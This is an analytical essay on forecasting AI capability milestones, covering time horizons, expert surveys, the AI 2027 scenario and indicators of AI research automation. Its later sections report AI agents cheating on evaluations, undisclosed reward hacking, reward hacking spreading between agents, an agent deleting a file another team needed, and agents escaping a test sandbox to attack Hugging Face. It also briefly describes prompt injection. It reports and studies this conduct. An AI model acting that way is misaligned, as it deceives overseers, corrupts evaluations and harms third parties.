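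However, such an index is harder to interpret, as Nguyen and Fithian point out. A horizon of five hours at least describes a length of work, but a planner cannot tell from an index score what a system can do. To match a score to the month-long project, someone would have to find out which scores went with success on similar projects. An indirect conversion can be badly wrong. Naam converted Epoch's index into 80% horizons and got an estimate for OpenAI's agents that was far too long. The same method gave horizons 41 times as long as those Google's systems achieved in Google's own work.

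*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) compared the index with real work more directly by giving six AI models tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The index can rank models correctly without showing how far the best one is from meeting that standard.

It is better suited to comparing rates of progress. METR used it to estimate that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times (summarised in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Even this comparison assumes that one point means the same amount of progress at both ends of the scale. Nguyen and Fithian found a flat stretch in METR's tasks, which is a reason to check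 this assumption.

### How to recognise a failing indicator

The first sign of *saturation* is often uncertainty in the results. Leading systems bunch together near the top score, their confidence intervals stretch upward, and testers start to publish wide ranges. In 2026, for example, testers tried to measure how long a task GPT-6 Astra could do without writing out its reasoning. The model came close to the maximum score on their tasks, so *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives only a rough range, from eight minutes to an hour. A flat line at the top of a chart may mean that AI is still improving but the test can no longer measure it. Readers can check how many tasks the best system still fails, and whether those tasks are hard or broken.

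*Contamination* means that a system has seen the test questions or answers during training. It makes a system look more capable than it is, and can happen by accident when developers collect training text from the internet. In 2026 Sarma and colleagues reported that researchers had documented contamination across widely used tests. METR tries to prevent it by keeping some tasks private. When METR tests an open-weight system through another company's servers, it requires the company not to keep the data.

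The best sign of contamination is a gap between a system's scores on old questions and on new ones of equal difficulty. Suppose a system gets 80 of 100 old questions right but only 60 of 100 new ones. Chance would rarely produce so large a gap, but with 20 questions in each group, the same percentages could easily be luck. Another sign is a much higher score on questions published before the system's training ended than on later ones. Sarma and colleagues recommend tests that add new questions every month or generate them as the system takes the test.

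*Test-specific training* is harder to detect, because a system that has practised the kind of task in a test, without seeing the actual questions, may do just as well on fresh ones. *How to game the METR plot* argues that METR's horizons are vulnerable to this. Most tasks in the range that mattered most for leading systems at the time were cybersecurity contests and machine-learning engineering, and OpenAI had openly trained its Codex models for those skills. The essay does not accuse companies of training for these skills to improve their METR scores, and it does not measure how much the training raised the scores.

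That range contained only 14 tasks. If the horizon depended on those tasks alone, going from seven successes to eight would raise the horizon of a system with GPT-5's *β* by about 40%, and going from seven to nine would roughly double it. The rest of METR's tasks make the actual effect smaller, but a small lead over another system is still weak evidence of a real difference.

High scores from systems trained this way may reflect real improvement at cybersecurity and machine learning, but they do not show that the systems have improved as much at everything else. Scores that rise much faster on the tested kind of work than on related work that developers have less reason to practise can suggest that the improvement is uneven. The gap between METR's software tasks and its judgement tasks fits this pattern, though it could also arise because judgement is harder to train.

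## Putting dates on milestones

A planner who has an indicator and a target for it still needs to estimate when the indicator will reach the target. People usually do this by extending a trend, asking experts, or estimating the time between successive milestones and adding up the estimates.

### Extending a trend

If the best AI system's 50% time horizon doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it will be 2^(*t*/*d*) times as long as it is today. Setting that equal to the target and solving for *t* gives

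time to target = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ current value)

Suppose the horizon is 16 hours, roughly the most that version 1.1 of METR's tasks could measure, and the target is 160 hours. A tenfold increase takes about 3.3 doublings, which is about 13 months if each doubling takes four months and about 23 months if each takes seven, METR's original estimate.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026) gives METR's fitted doubling time since 2023 as about 129 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158. That would put the 160-hour horizon 11 to 17 months away. But the interval assumes a constant doubling time since 2023, and the choice of period can matter more than the statistical error. ryan_greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, 185 for 2024 and 210 for the longer run. Those figures would put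 the 160-hour horizon 15 to 23 months away.

The trend can also change. *METR time horizons*, an essay on METR's January 2026 update, predicted that the growth of time horizons would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) used a sizeable share of developers' computing power. A company can quickly multiply a small part of its budget, but not a large part. By November the slowdown had not appeared, and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

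Cotra had extended the trend in January 2026, starting from a horizon of about five hours. At a little under two doublings a year, the horizon would reach somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra raised this forecast to 24 hours in case the recent trend was faster, and gave a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than 40. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours. By November, the best systems could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, which is near the top of Cotra's range.

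An error in the target can shift the date as much as an error in the slope. For the month-long project, the 80% pass mark corresponds to a 50% horizon of about 880 hours rather than 160. Reaching 880 hours from 16 takes 5.8 doublings, or 23 months at four months each. That is ten months longer than reaching 160 hours, and a doubling time of seven months instead of four would delay the 160-hour date by the same amount. If real projects are also harder than test tasks by the 33-fold margin that Naam found at OpenAI, reaching the target takes another five doublings, or 20 months.

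The current time horizon usually matters less. METR corrected an early estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 12, which delays a projected date by only a month at the four-month pace. Metavert also reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes as illegitimate. Even if such cheating had doubled the measured horizon, correcting for it would delay the date by one doubling time.

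### Asking experts

When there is no trend to extend, forecasters often ask experts. The best-known surveys come from Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group that surveys people who have published at leading machine-learning conferences. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, describe how the 2016 survey worked. Half of the 352 respondents received fixed probabilities and estimated how many years it would take to reach each one, while the other half received fixed years and estimated a probability for each. The researchers then turned each person's answers into a probability distribution and combined the distributions.

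The median dates for a 50% chance of each milestone show that the wide gap between high-level machine intelligence and full automation of labour was not unique to the 2023 survey.

| Survey | High-level machine intelligence | All jobs, or "full automation of labour" |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

Sarma and colleagues report that framing the question differently can shift the forecast date for the same milestone by 10 to 15 years. A planner can therefore learn almost nothing about the time between two milestones by subtracting one forecast date from the other.

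Comparing answers to the same question over time is safer, but the median date for high-level machine intelligence barely moved for six years, then jumped in 2023. ChatGPT came out between the last two surveys, so respondents had good reason to revise their views. Still, if a year of news can move the median that far, respondents can't have had firm grounds for the date they gave before.

The answers also depend on who responds. In their own 2018 survey, Gruetzemacher and colleagues avoided terms such as AGI and asked when AI could do given shares of the tasks people are paid to do. The median answer was 25 years for 90% of tasks and 50 years for 99%. People at a conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates, with less uncertainty, than people at two general AI conferences. The first group may have known more about the subject, but people who already expected human-level AI soon were probably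 also more likely to attend that conference.

The choice of average also affects the forecast. For a single broadly capable system that could do 99% of tasks, the median forecast was 50 years and the mean was 106, because a few respondents gave extremely distant dates.

For its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the Forecasting Research Institute surveys the same people repeatedly over three years, which makes it easier to tell changes of mind from changes in who answered. In spring 2026 it asked them about AGI, using unusually detailed criteria. The system has to be on the market. It has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running it may cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour. The milestone counts as reached when more than half of the panel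 agrees that AGI exists.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100. Assuming it does, experts put the median date at 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

The 2050 median is conditional, so these figures imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%). The overall chance would reach 50% in the late 2050s. These estimates are approximate because the medians come from separate answers. The institute also describes the milestone in a footnote as beating "the top human performance", which is a higher bar than the 90th percentile.

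Using the panel as judge also complicates the forecasts, because panelists must predict how the panel will vote as well as how the technology will develop. The institute had to revise an earlier report (discussed under Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*) after readers noticed that it presented predictions about panelists' future judgements as ordinary probabilities.

The same survey asked about time horizons, so the experts' forecasts can be compared with the trend. The best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. That implies a doubling time of about seven months. Before the survey closed, METR measured just over three hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

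The median expert predicted that the 80% horizon would reach eight hours in 2030, and the median superforecaster predicted 2028. Going from three hours to eight takes about 1.4 doublings, or less than ten months even at the slow pace of one doubling every seven months. Together, the experts' two median forecasts imply that progress would slow after 2026 to roughly one doubling every three years. Some experts may have expected a slowdown, or doubted that METR would have enough long tasks to measure an eight-hour horizon, but it seems more likely that many didn't do the calculation.

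Experts have underestimated the pace of AI progress elsewhere too. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a median forecast of 60% that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The Riemann hypothesis, one of these problems, was proved using AI in November 2026. This suggests that the experts put too much weight on later years, although one early success doesn't refute a 60% forecast.

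### AI 2027 and its chain of milestones

When an event has no usable trend, forecasters can also date a nearby milestone and then estimate how long each later one will take. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, founded the organisation.

The scenario's central milestone, in March 2027, is a *superhuman coder*, an AI system that can do all the engineering in AI research. Superhuman coders help build a *superhuman AI researcher*, which can do the rest of the research too. That system helps build better ones, and superintelligence arrives by the end of the year.

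To estimate a gap, the forecasters first asked how long people would need to cross it without AI. For the step from coder to researcher, their answer was perhaps five years, according to a sympathetic commenter on the newsletter Interconnects. They then adjusted for how much AI would speed up the work. If AI made research ten times as fast, five years of human research would take six months. Each milestone also makes research faster, which shortens the later gaps.

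Some contributors to AI 2027 expected slower progress than the scenario depicts. FutureSearch (2025), which co-wrote the timelines forecast, predicted that superhuman coders would take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters thought. Scott Alexander, a co-author of the scenario, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 before publication, and suggested reading the scenario as a fast case, at about the 80th percentile of speed.

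One early criticism concerned the curve used to date the superhuman coder. The curve was *superexponential*, meaning that each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, an endless series of doublings fits into 40 months. The first 3.3 doublings would take 12 months, compared with 13 if every doubling took four months, so the two curves are hard to tell apart using early data. Ten doublings would take 26 months instead of 40, so the choice of curve matters a great deal for later dates.

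After GPT-5 came out in August 2025 with an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, a commenter on tdo's discussion thread pointed out that *AI 2027*'s curve reached four hours by the end of that year. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) replied in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the published graph contained an error. Progress had been 0.66 times as fast as the published curve, but 1.04 times as fast as a central run of the model behind it.

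### The revised model

The AI Futures Project replaced that model with the AI Futures Model, which it has revised several times in 2026. The new model's first major milestone is an *automated coder*, a system good enough that an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He also cut the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much. The lower target alone removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months. Nobody has a test that shows what the right target is.

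In their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged that perhaps no finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder. They added two other ways to date its arrival, using AI companies' revenue and *coding uplift*, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. They applied the extrapolation formula to uplift minus one, since an uplift of one means AI gives no help.

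Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 and would have to reach about 20, with a doubling time of five months. The quantity that doubles is uplift minus 1, so it has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the date around May 2028. The date depends much more on the starting point here than it does for horizons. If the true uplift were 1.2, the top of the range in a METR study that probably underestimated it, uplift minus 1 would start at 0.2 and take nearly three years to reach 19.

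The three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the same people chose the inputs for all three, and the AI Futures Project acknowledged that they might have been unconsciously biased toward their existing views. Agreement between separate teams would have been better evidence.

Three months later, the model turned out to have underestimated how soon AI would speed up AI progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attributed most of the roughly twofold speed-up in Anthropic's progress to AI. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI had raised the pace of progress to about 1.7 times its historical rate. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given this less than a 4% chance by November.

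All the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. In both forecasts, they assume that nobody deliberately slows development. Their methods gave median dates for the superhuman researcher ranging from February 2027 to mid-2028.

These methods rely heavily on evidence from one company, and much of the redacted part of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. A lot could depend on that evidence. Cotra (2026) shows in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration of AI research compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

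In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) largely accepts that Anthropic has sped up but doubts that AI labour caused most of the increase. Companies whose researchers become more productive have good reason to give them more computing for experiments, which could explain much of it. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up as high as 12 times. Tadepalli calculates that even a sevenfold speed-up would mean Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median respondent would give up 40% of their colleagues to avoid going back to an older model. Tadepalli estimates that this implies a speed-up of only 1.3 times.

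This objection matters because only the part of the acceleration that AI causes can feed back on itself. Tadepalli's other main objection is that the last step of the chain, from a superhuman AI researcher to superhuman ability in every field, might require data that is slow to collect, however good the researcher is. METR studied AI research at Anthropic, so its findings provide little evidence about that step.

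### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* made enough dated predictions for people to check its early steps. The table compares some of them with what happened.

| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a software benchmark, by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| $18 billion in annualised revenue for the leading company by late 2025 | About $20 billion |
| A $500 billion valuation in June 2025 | October 2025 |
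| Useful but unreliable AI agents in 2025 | Broadly correct |
| A lead of three to nine months for the top company | Zero to two months |
| China consolidates its AI projects in mid-2026 | No sign of it by August 2026 |

Lifland and Kokotajlo also estimated how fast each quantity was moving compared with the scenario. In February 2026, they put the overall pace at about 65% of the scenario's. At that pace, the scenario's rise from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of happening within 2027. By August, they had raised the estimate to 70–90%.

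The overall grade depends on how the graders combine the results. In February, weighting all 15 predictions equally would have given 75%, because seven of them concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule. The AI Futures Project preferred to average over categories, because it cared more about what AI could do with that computing power.

A discussion in the newsletter Second Thoughts objected that the 65% hid a score of 17% for how much AI was speeding up AI research, which drives the rest of the scenario. One of the forecasters replied that the low score came mostly from their having lowered their estimate of the starting speed-up. By November, according to Lifland and colleagues, METR's findings had put the same quantity about five months ahead of the scenario.

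Yet that month Naam calculated that the scenario's 80% horizons were more than 110 times as long as those of AI systems doing real work at OpenAI and Google. The two findings are compatible, because AI may speed up research considerably without completing long projects alone, but a single percentage can't express both.

The forecasters did most of this grading themselves. An independent project, the *AI 2027 Tracker*, gives each prediction a status, such as "Ahead" or "Behind", and lists the evidence for and against. But it uses the forecasters' grades as one of its reference points, so it isn't a completely separate check.

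### Why errors along a chain go together

If one milestone in a chain comes late, every later step starts late. Estimates of the gaps between milestones also tend to be wrong in the same direction, because the errors share causes. A shortage of chips would slow every step, and forecasters who overestimate how much AI speeds up research will underestimate all the later gaps.

Suppose a chain has three gaps, and the typical error (standard deviation) in each is 12 months. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the typical error in the final date is 12 × √3, or about 21 months. If they all go the same way by the same amount, it is 36 months.

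A fast chain is also more likely when its steps share causes. If each of three steps has a 70% chance of going as fast as a scenario predicts, and the steps are independent, the chance that all three do is 0.7³, or 34%. If a single factor decides all three, the chance is 70%. Critics who multiply the probabilities of the steps as if they were independent can therefore underestimate how likely a scenario is. Tadepalli and the AI Futures Project disagree partly about how far the steps share causes, since a separate bottleneck could hold up the last step even if the earlier ones went quickly.

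### Asking for a spread of dates

Forecasters can show this uncertainty by giving several dates, such as those by which they see a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of the milestone, along with the chance that it never happens. A single date is ambiguous because it could be the most likely year or the year by which the forecaster sees a 50% chance. In *AI 2027*, 2027 was Kokotajlo's most likely year, but Kokotajlo thought a later arrival was more likely than not. The 50% date was later because a milestone can arrive decades after the most likely year but only a few years before it.

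The early dates are often the most useful. The experts' answers in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, but someone who read only "2050" might put off preparing until the 2040s.

The range in one person's forecast is usually too narrow to represent a whole field. Murphy and colleagues found that experts' own uncertainty accounted for only about half of the variation in their panel's forecasts. The rest came from disagreement between experts, which a planner who relied on a single expert would miss.

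Giving a range of dates also makes mistakes easier to find. Because the August version of the AI Futures Model gave a range, the AI Futures Project could see that November's result lay in the top 4% and start looking for what it had got wrong. More evidence won't always narrow the range, though. In an exchange with a reader, the project said it expected another year of data to reduce its uncertainty on average. But if progress turned out slower than expected, the range could widen, partly because growth in computing power and research staff is likely to slow later on.

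## Choosing milestones that warn of danger in time

A forecaster can estimate when AI systems will reach a milestone without knowing whether people will still have time to act afterward. A safety milestone therefore has to pass three tests. AI systems should reach it well before the harm becomes possible. It should track the danger, not only the general capability of AI systems. People outside the company that built a system should be able to tell that the system has reached it.

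### How early is early enough

Suppose AI systems will be able to carry out a serious cyberattack on their own once their 50% time horizon reaches 160 hours, and a government picks 20 hours as its warning milestone. The harmful level is three doublings above the milestone. If horizons double every four months, the attack becomes possible 12 months after a system reaches the milestone.

Testing will take up some of the government's 12 months. If testers need three months to get access to a new system, run their tasks and report, nine months remain. These nine months are the *warning time*, the interval between detecting a milestone and the harm it warns of. If hospitals and power companies need ten months to fix their software, they will finish one month too late.

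Moving the milestone one doubling earlier, to 10 hours, adds four months of warning. The attack is then 16 months away, which leaves three months to spare after detection and response.

In general, a milestone comes early enough if

doubling time × log₂(harmful level ÷ milestone level) ≥ detection time + response time

In this example the right side is 13 months, or 3.25 doublings. The milestone can therefore be no higher than about 17 hours, a little over a tenth of the harmful level.

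Planners can also reduce the right side of the formula. If the hospitals prepared early and cut their response time from ten months to six, the original 20-hour milestone would leave three months to spare, the same margin as moving the milestone. The harmful level is usually the hardest number to know. If attacks became possible at 80 hours instead of 160, the hospitals would have four months less to respond.

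An earlier milestone is also more likely to give a false alarm, because more can happen between a 10-hour horizon and a 160-hour one. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. Acting too early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

Testing the skills that a dangerous ability requires can provide earlier milestones. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* scores basic precursor skills separately from simplified versions of AI research and self-replication (an AI system copying itself onto other computers). For instance, an agent that can't yet replicate itself might already be able to rent a server.

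### What sudden jumps do to the sum

All of this assumes steady progress. In April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an essay on the new model, estimates the gain at about eight points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, based on a chart of Anthropic's own scores. A gain of that size had previously taken about six months.

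If the same thing happened to time horizons just after a system reached the milestone, we would lose four months of warning. A lasting acceleration would also reduce the warning. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that growth in its index accelerated by 90% in April 2024, and that growth in METR's time horizons accelerated by 40% in October 2024. Another 40% acceleration would shorten a four-month doubling time to 2.9 months. The table applies both changes to the invented cyberattack.

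| Progress after the milestone | Milestone at 20 hours | Milestone at 10 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Steady, doubling every four months | 1 month short | 3 months to spare |
| One jump that skips four months | 5 months short | 1 month short |
| 40% faster throughout | 4.4 months short | 1.6 months short |

A jump in capability can also take a system well past the milestone. If the best system has a horizon just under 20 hours and its successor has one of 80, the attack is only four months away when the milestone is passed, and testing takes three of those months. A 10-hour milestone would have been passed about four months before the jump, giving the defenders five months instead of one. They would still be late, but the extra time is a good reason to set several milestones at intervals.

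After a jump, planners also have to estimate the new rate of progress. Anthropic's estimates show the rate nearly doubling if the break in the trend comes at Claude Opus 4.5, and more than quadrupling if it comes at Opus 4.6. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that the jump may have been temporary, because Mythos Preview seems to belong to a new, larger class of model. It also suggests that Anthropic may have tuned its models to its internal tests. Even a temporary jump reduces warning time unless slower progress afterwards makes up for it. A cautious planner would calculate warning time using a shorter doubling time than the current one.

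Testers may also be unable to tell whether a model has reached a milestone. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it found that the model's time horizon depended heavily on how testers treated its attempts to cheat. According to R&D World, the horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR trusted none of these figures. A government using the 20-hour milestone would not have known whether the model had yet to reach it or had already passed the 160-hour level at which attacks become possible.

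### Telling danger apart from general ability

In 2024 Richard Ren and colleagues published *Safetywashing*, a study of whether safety benchmarks measure anything that ordinary capability benchmarks miss. They collected the scores of dozens of language models on common capability benchmarks and used principal component analysis to find the one combination of scores that best accounted for the differences between models, which they treated as a measure of general ability. Then, for each safety benchmark, they calculated how closely the models' ranking by safety score matched their ranking by general ability.

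They used Spearman's rank correlation. For *n* models without ties, it is

*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² ÷ (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Say that five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on ability and 2, 1, 3, 4, 5 on a safety benchmark. The squared differences add up to 2, and *ρ* is 0.9, so the safety benchmark adds little information about which model is safer. If the safety ranks were 3, 5, 1, 4, 2, the squared differences would add up to 26 and *ρ* would be −0.3.

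Scores on many safety benchmarks, including well-known tests of truthfulness and moral knowledge, closely followed general ability. A company could train a larger model and present its higher scores as progress in safety, which Ren and colleagues called "safetywashing". Scores on tests of bias and of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) mostly did not follow ability. More capable models were more dangerous on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons.

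A safety gain can be real despite a strong correlation. If larger models repeat fewer falsehoods, their users are better off. The complaint is that the gain would have come without safety work, so the score can't show whether that work achieved anything. The correlations also come from 2024 models, and new training methods could change them.

If models' knowledge about weapons rises with their general ability, an index of general ability can give a reasonable warning of that danger, provided that someone works out which score matters. The index is no use for a danger that can grow while ability stays the same, such as a model becoming more willing to deceive people.

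Ren and colleagues recommended that designers of safety benchmarks report how closely scores correlate with models' ability. Several of them then helped to build MASK, a 2025 benchmark that separates honesty from accuracy. Testers ask a model a neutral question to learn what it treats as true, then pressure it to say something else, for example by casting it as a company's spokesperson. A model that contradicts its earlier answer counts as dishonest, even if that answer was wrong. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest.

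Testers have since found something similar with cheating. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it examined sometimes broke the rules of its cybersecurity tests, for instance by searching the internet for solutions or attacking a computer that was not the target. Cheating did not consistently rise or fall with capability. AISI thinks that how developers train a model, including how they train it to behave, strongly affects how often it cheats.

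### Similar ability, different behaviour

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan started a public record of how AI models behave in its safety tests. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* defines a model's cheating rate as the share of runs in which the agent cheated on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

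| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |

Models do not seem to stop cheating just because they become more capable. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 also top Epoch's capability index, according to Hong, but AISI's results and the differences between models from the same company are evidence against a general trend. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, though both are highly capable, probably because Anthropic got better at training this behaviour away. Small differences in the table may be due to chance, since the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, but the difference between Fable and Grok is far too large for that.

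A low cheating rate is also weak evidence about other behaviour. Gray Swan tests how well agents resist *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in a file or web page that the agent reads. Faisal notes that Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest on that test.

Even one model's cheating rate can change drastically with the wording of its instructions. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, told OpenAI's Astra that the test measured "your ability to play chess", and Astra secretly used a chess program in all 20 attempts. When Hoang defined "your own ability" as the model's own knowledge and reasoning, Astra used the program in none of five attempts. Some of what testers call cheating may therefore be a model taking the more convenient reading of a vague instruction. AISI's models also sometimes described their rule-breaking as allowed.

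Agents can also behave differently when they work with others. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents from six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat succeed. On a new task with no teammates' work to copy, 70% of agents that had seen a successful cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen nothing. A developer that tests one agent at a time could easily miss this effect.

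Danger depends on both ability and behaviour. Suppose a company's agents carry out a million runs a day and cheat in 0.8% of them, or 8,000 a day. If one cheat in a million causes serious damage, the company can expect an incident about every four months. If the agents become capable enough that one cheat in 10,000 causes serious damage, it can expect nearly one incident a day, even though the cheating rate has not changed.

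Faisal describes a similar case from July 2026, in which OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, while trying to trick the automatic scorer. Less capable agents with the same inclination would not have got out. A planner worried about such attacks should therefore watch two milestones, whether agents can break out of a standard test environment and how often they overstep their instructions.

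### Watching AI research automation from outside

According to Sarma and colleagues, the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains in capability is how much AI speeds up AI research. Rapid gains would shorten every warning time calculated above. But the companies doing the research are in the best position to measure this speedup, and Sarma and colleagues expect outsiders' guesses to be far less reliable.

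Outsiders may soon see even less. Of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear opinion, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research in-house, and a fifth expected companies to release them. Interviewees gave competition and limited computing power as reasons for keeping the models internal. One estimated that $100,000 of computing might do research worth $1,000,000 in salaries, in which case selling that computing to customers would make little sense. Others thought companies would have to release their best models to keep investors happy.

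A company can also pass a milestone without anyone else noticing. Some of the researchers in those interviews wanted to see an AI system train a model with very little human help. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* describes something close to this. Sol carried out the later stages of Luna's training from a fairly vague prompt. The public knows about it because OpenAI chose to mention it. Outsiders also had to rely on OpenAI's own measurements when it said it had built an automated research intern.

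The available indicators of research automation give very different impressions:

| Indicator | Result | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code contributions that AI wrote | Over 90% at Anthropic, September 2026 | Anthropic |
| Share of research and development work that AI led | 26% at Anthropic, August 2026 | Anthropic, using its own models as raters |
| Share of a human method's gain that AI achieved alone | 15% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for Claude Fable 5, October 2026 | Epoch AI |

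The code figure, which Anthropic gave in a securities filing, is the easiest to misread. If engineers still write 100 lines a day and AI adds 900 lines of extra tests, AI has written 90% of the code without saving anyone time. Even if AI replaces 90% of the coding, an engineer who used to spend half the day on it still has the other half to do. The day's work then takes 55% as long, a speed-up of 1.8 times rather than ten. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, likewise guessed that productivity would less than double, partly because AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value.

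Anthropic's estimate of AI-led work is more informative. Campbell (2026) reported the figure in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, and *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026), from a Chinese technology news site, explains the method. The company sampled about 15,000 tasks from its records and internal messages for July and sorted them into categories. Claude investigated how people and AI shared the work in each category, and a separate copy of Claude rated the result on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. "Leading" is one step below full autonomy, which Claude had not reached in any category.

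By this measure, Claude's share rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Someone who checked once a year could have missed the whole rise. The measure's main weakness is that an Anthropic model rated the work of Anthropic models, and a slightly more generous reading of "lead" could change the figure a lot. Over 90% of the work was at the level of "collaboration" or higher.

This matters for one of Sarma and colleagues' proposed triggers. They suggest that planners revise their assumptions once AI systems have "substantially automated" more than 50% of AI research. In August, Anthropic was about halfway to that threshold if only work that AI leads counts, and well past it if collaboration counts too.

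Epoch AI's test is much harder. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked two models to invent something as good as a recent technique in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen the technique. They were given 3,000 hours of computing on AI chips, and had to come up with ideas, run the experiments and interpret the results without internet access. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but this fell to 15% after Owen and Bye accounted for how much it slowed down training. Claude Fable 5's method gave no improvement.

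Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and neither properly disclosed this. This is the cheating problem again, so people have to check everything the models report before using it. Newer models that probably knew the human technique from their training data still failed to match it, so coming up with ideas was not their only difficulty. The test covers only one technique, though, and models might do better at rediscovering others.

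These results can all be right, because an AI system can write most of the code and lead a quarter of the tasks while people still choose the questions and notice when an experiment makes no sense. The share of code written by AI is now nearly useless as a warning because it has almost no room left to rise. Epoch's score has plenty of room, but it may rise too late, since AI could speed up research a great deal before it can match a human discovery alone. The share of AI-led work is changing at about the right time to give warning, but it is the only one of the three that outsiders can't measure.

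Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* concedes that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up its own development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside AI companies.

### Feeling faster and working faster

Asking staff how much AI helps them is the simplest way to get such evidence, but their answers can be badly wrong, as a randomised trial by METR showed in 2025. METR recruited 16 experienced developers, who brought 246 tasks from open-source software projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI.

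Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, when they had actually taken 19% longer with AI. The size of the slowdown was uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer, but the developers' estimates were clearly wrong. Writing prompts, waiting for answers and correcting them all took time, and people who know a program well have less to gain from help.

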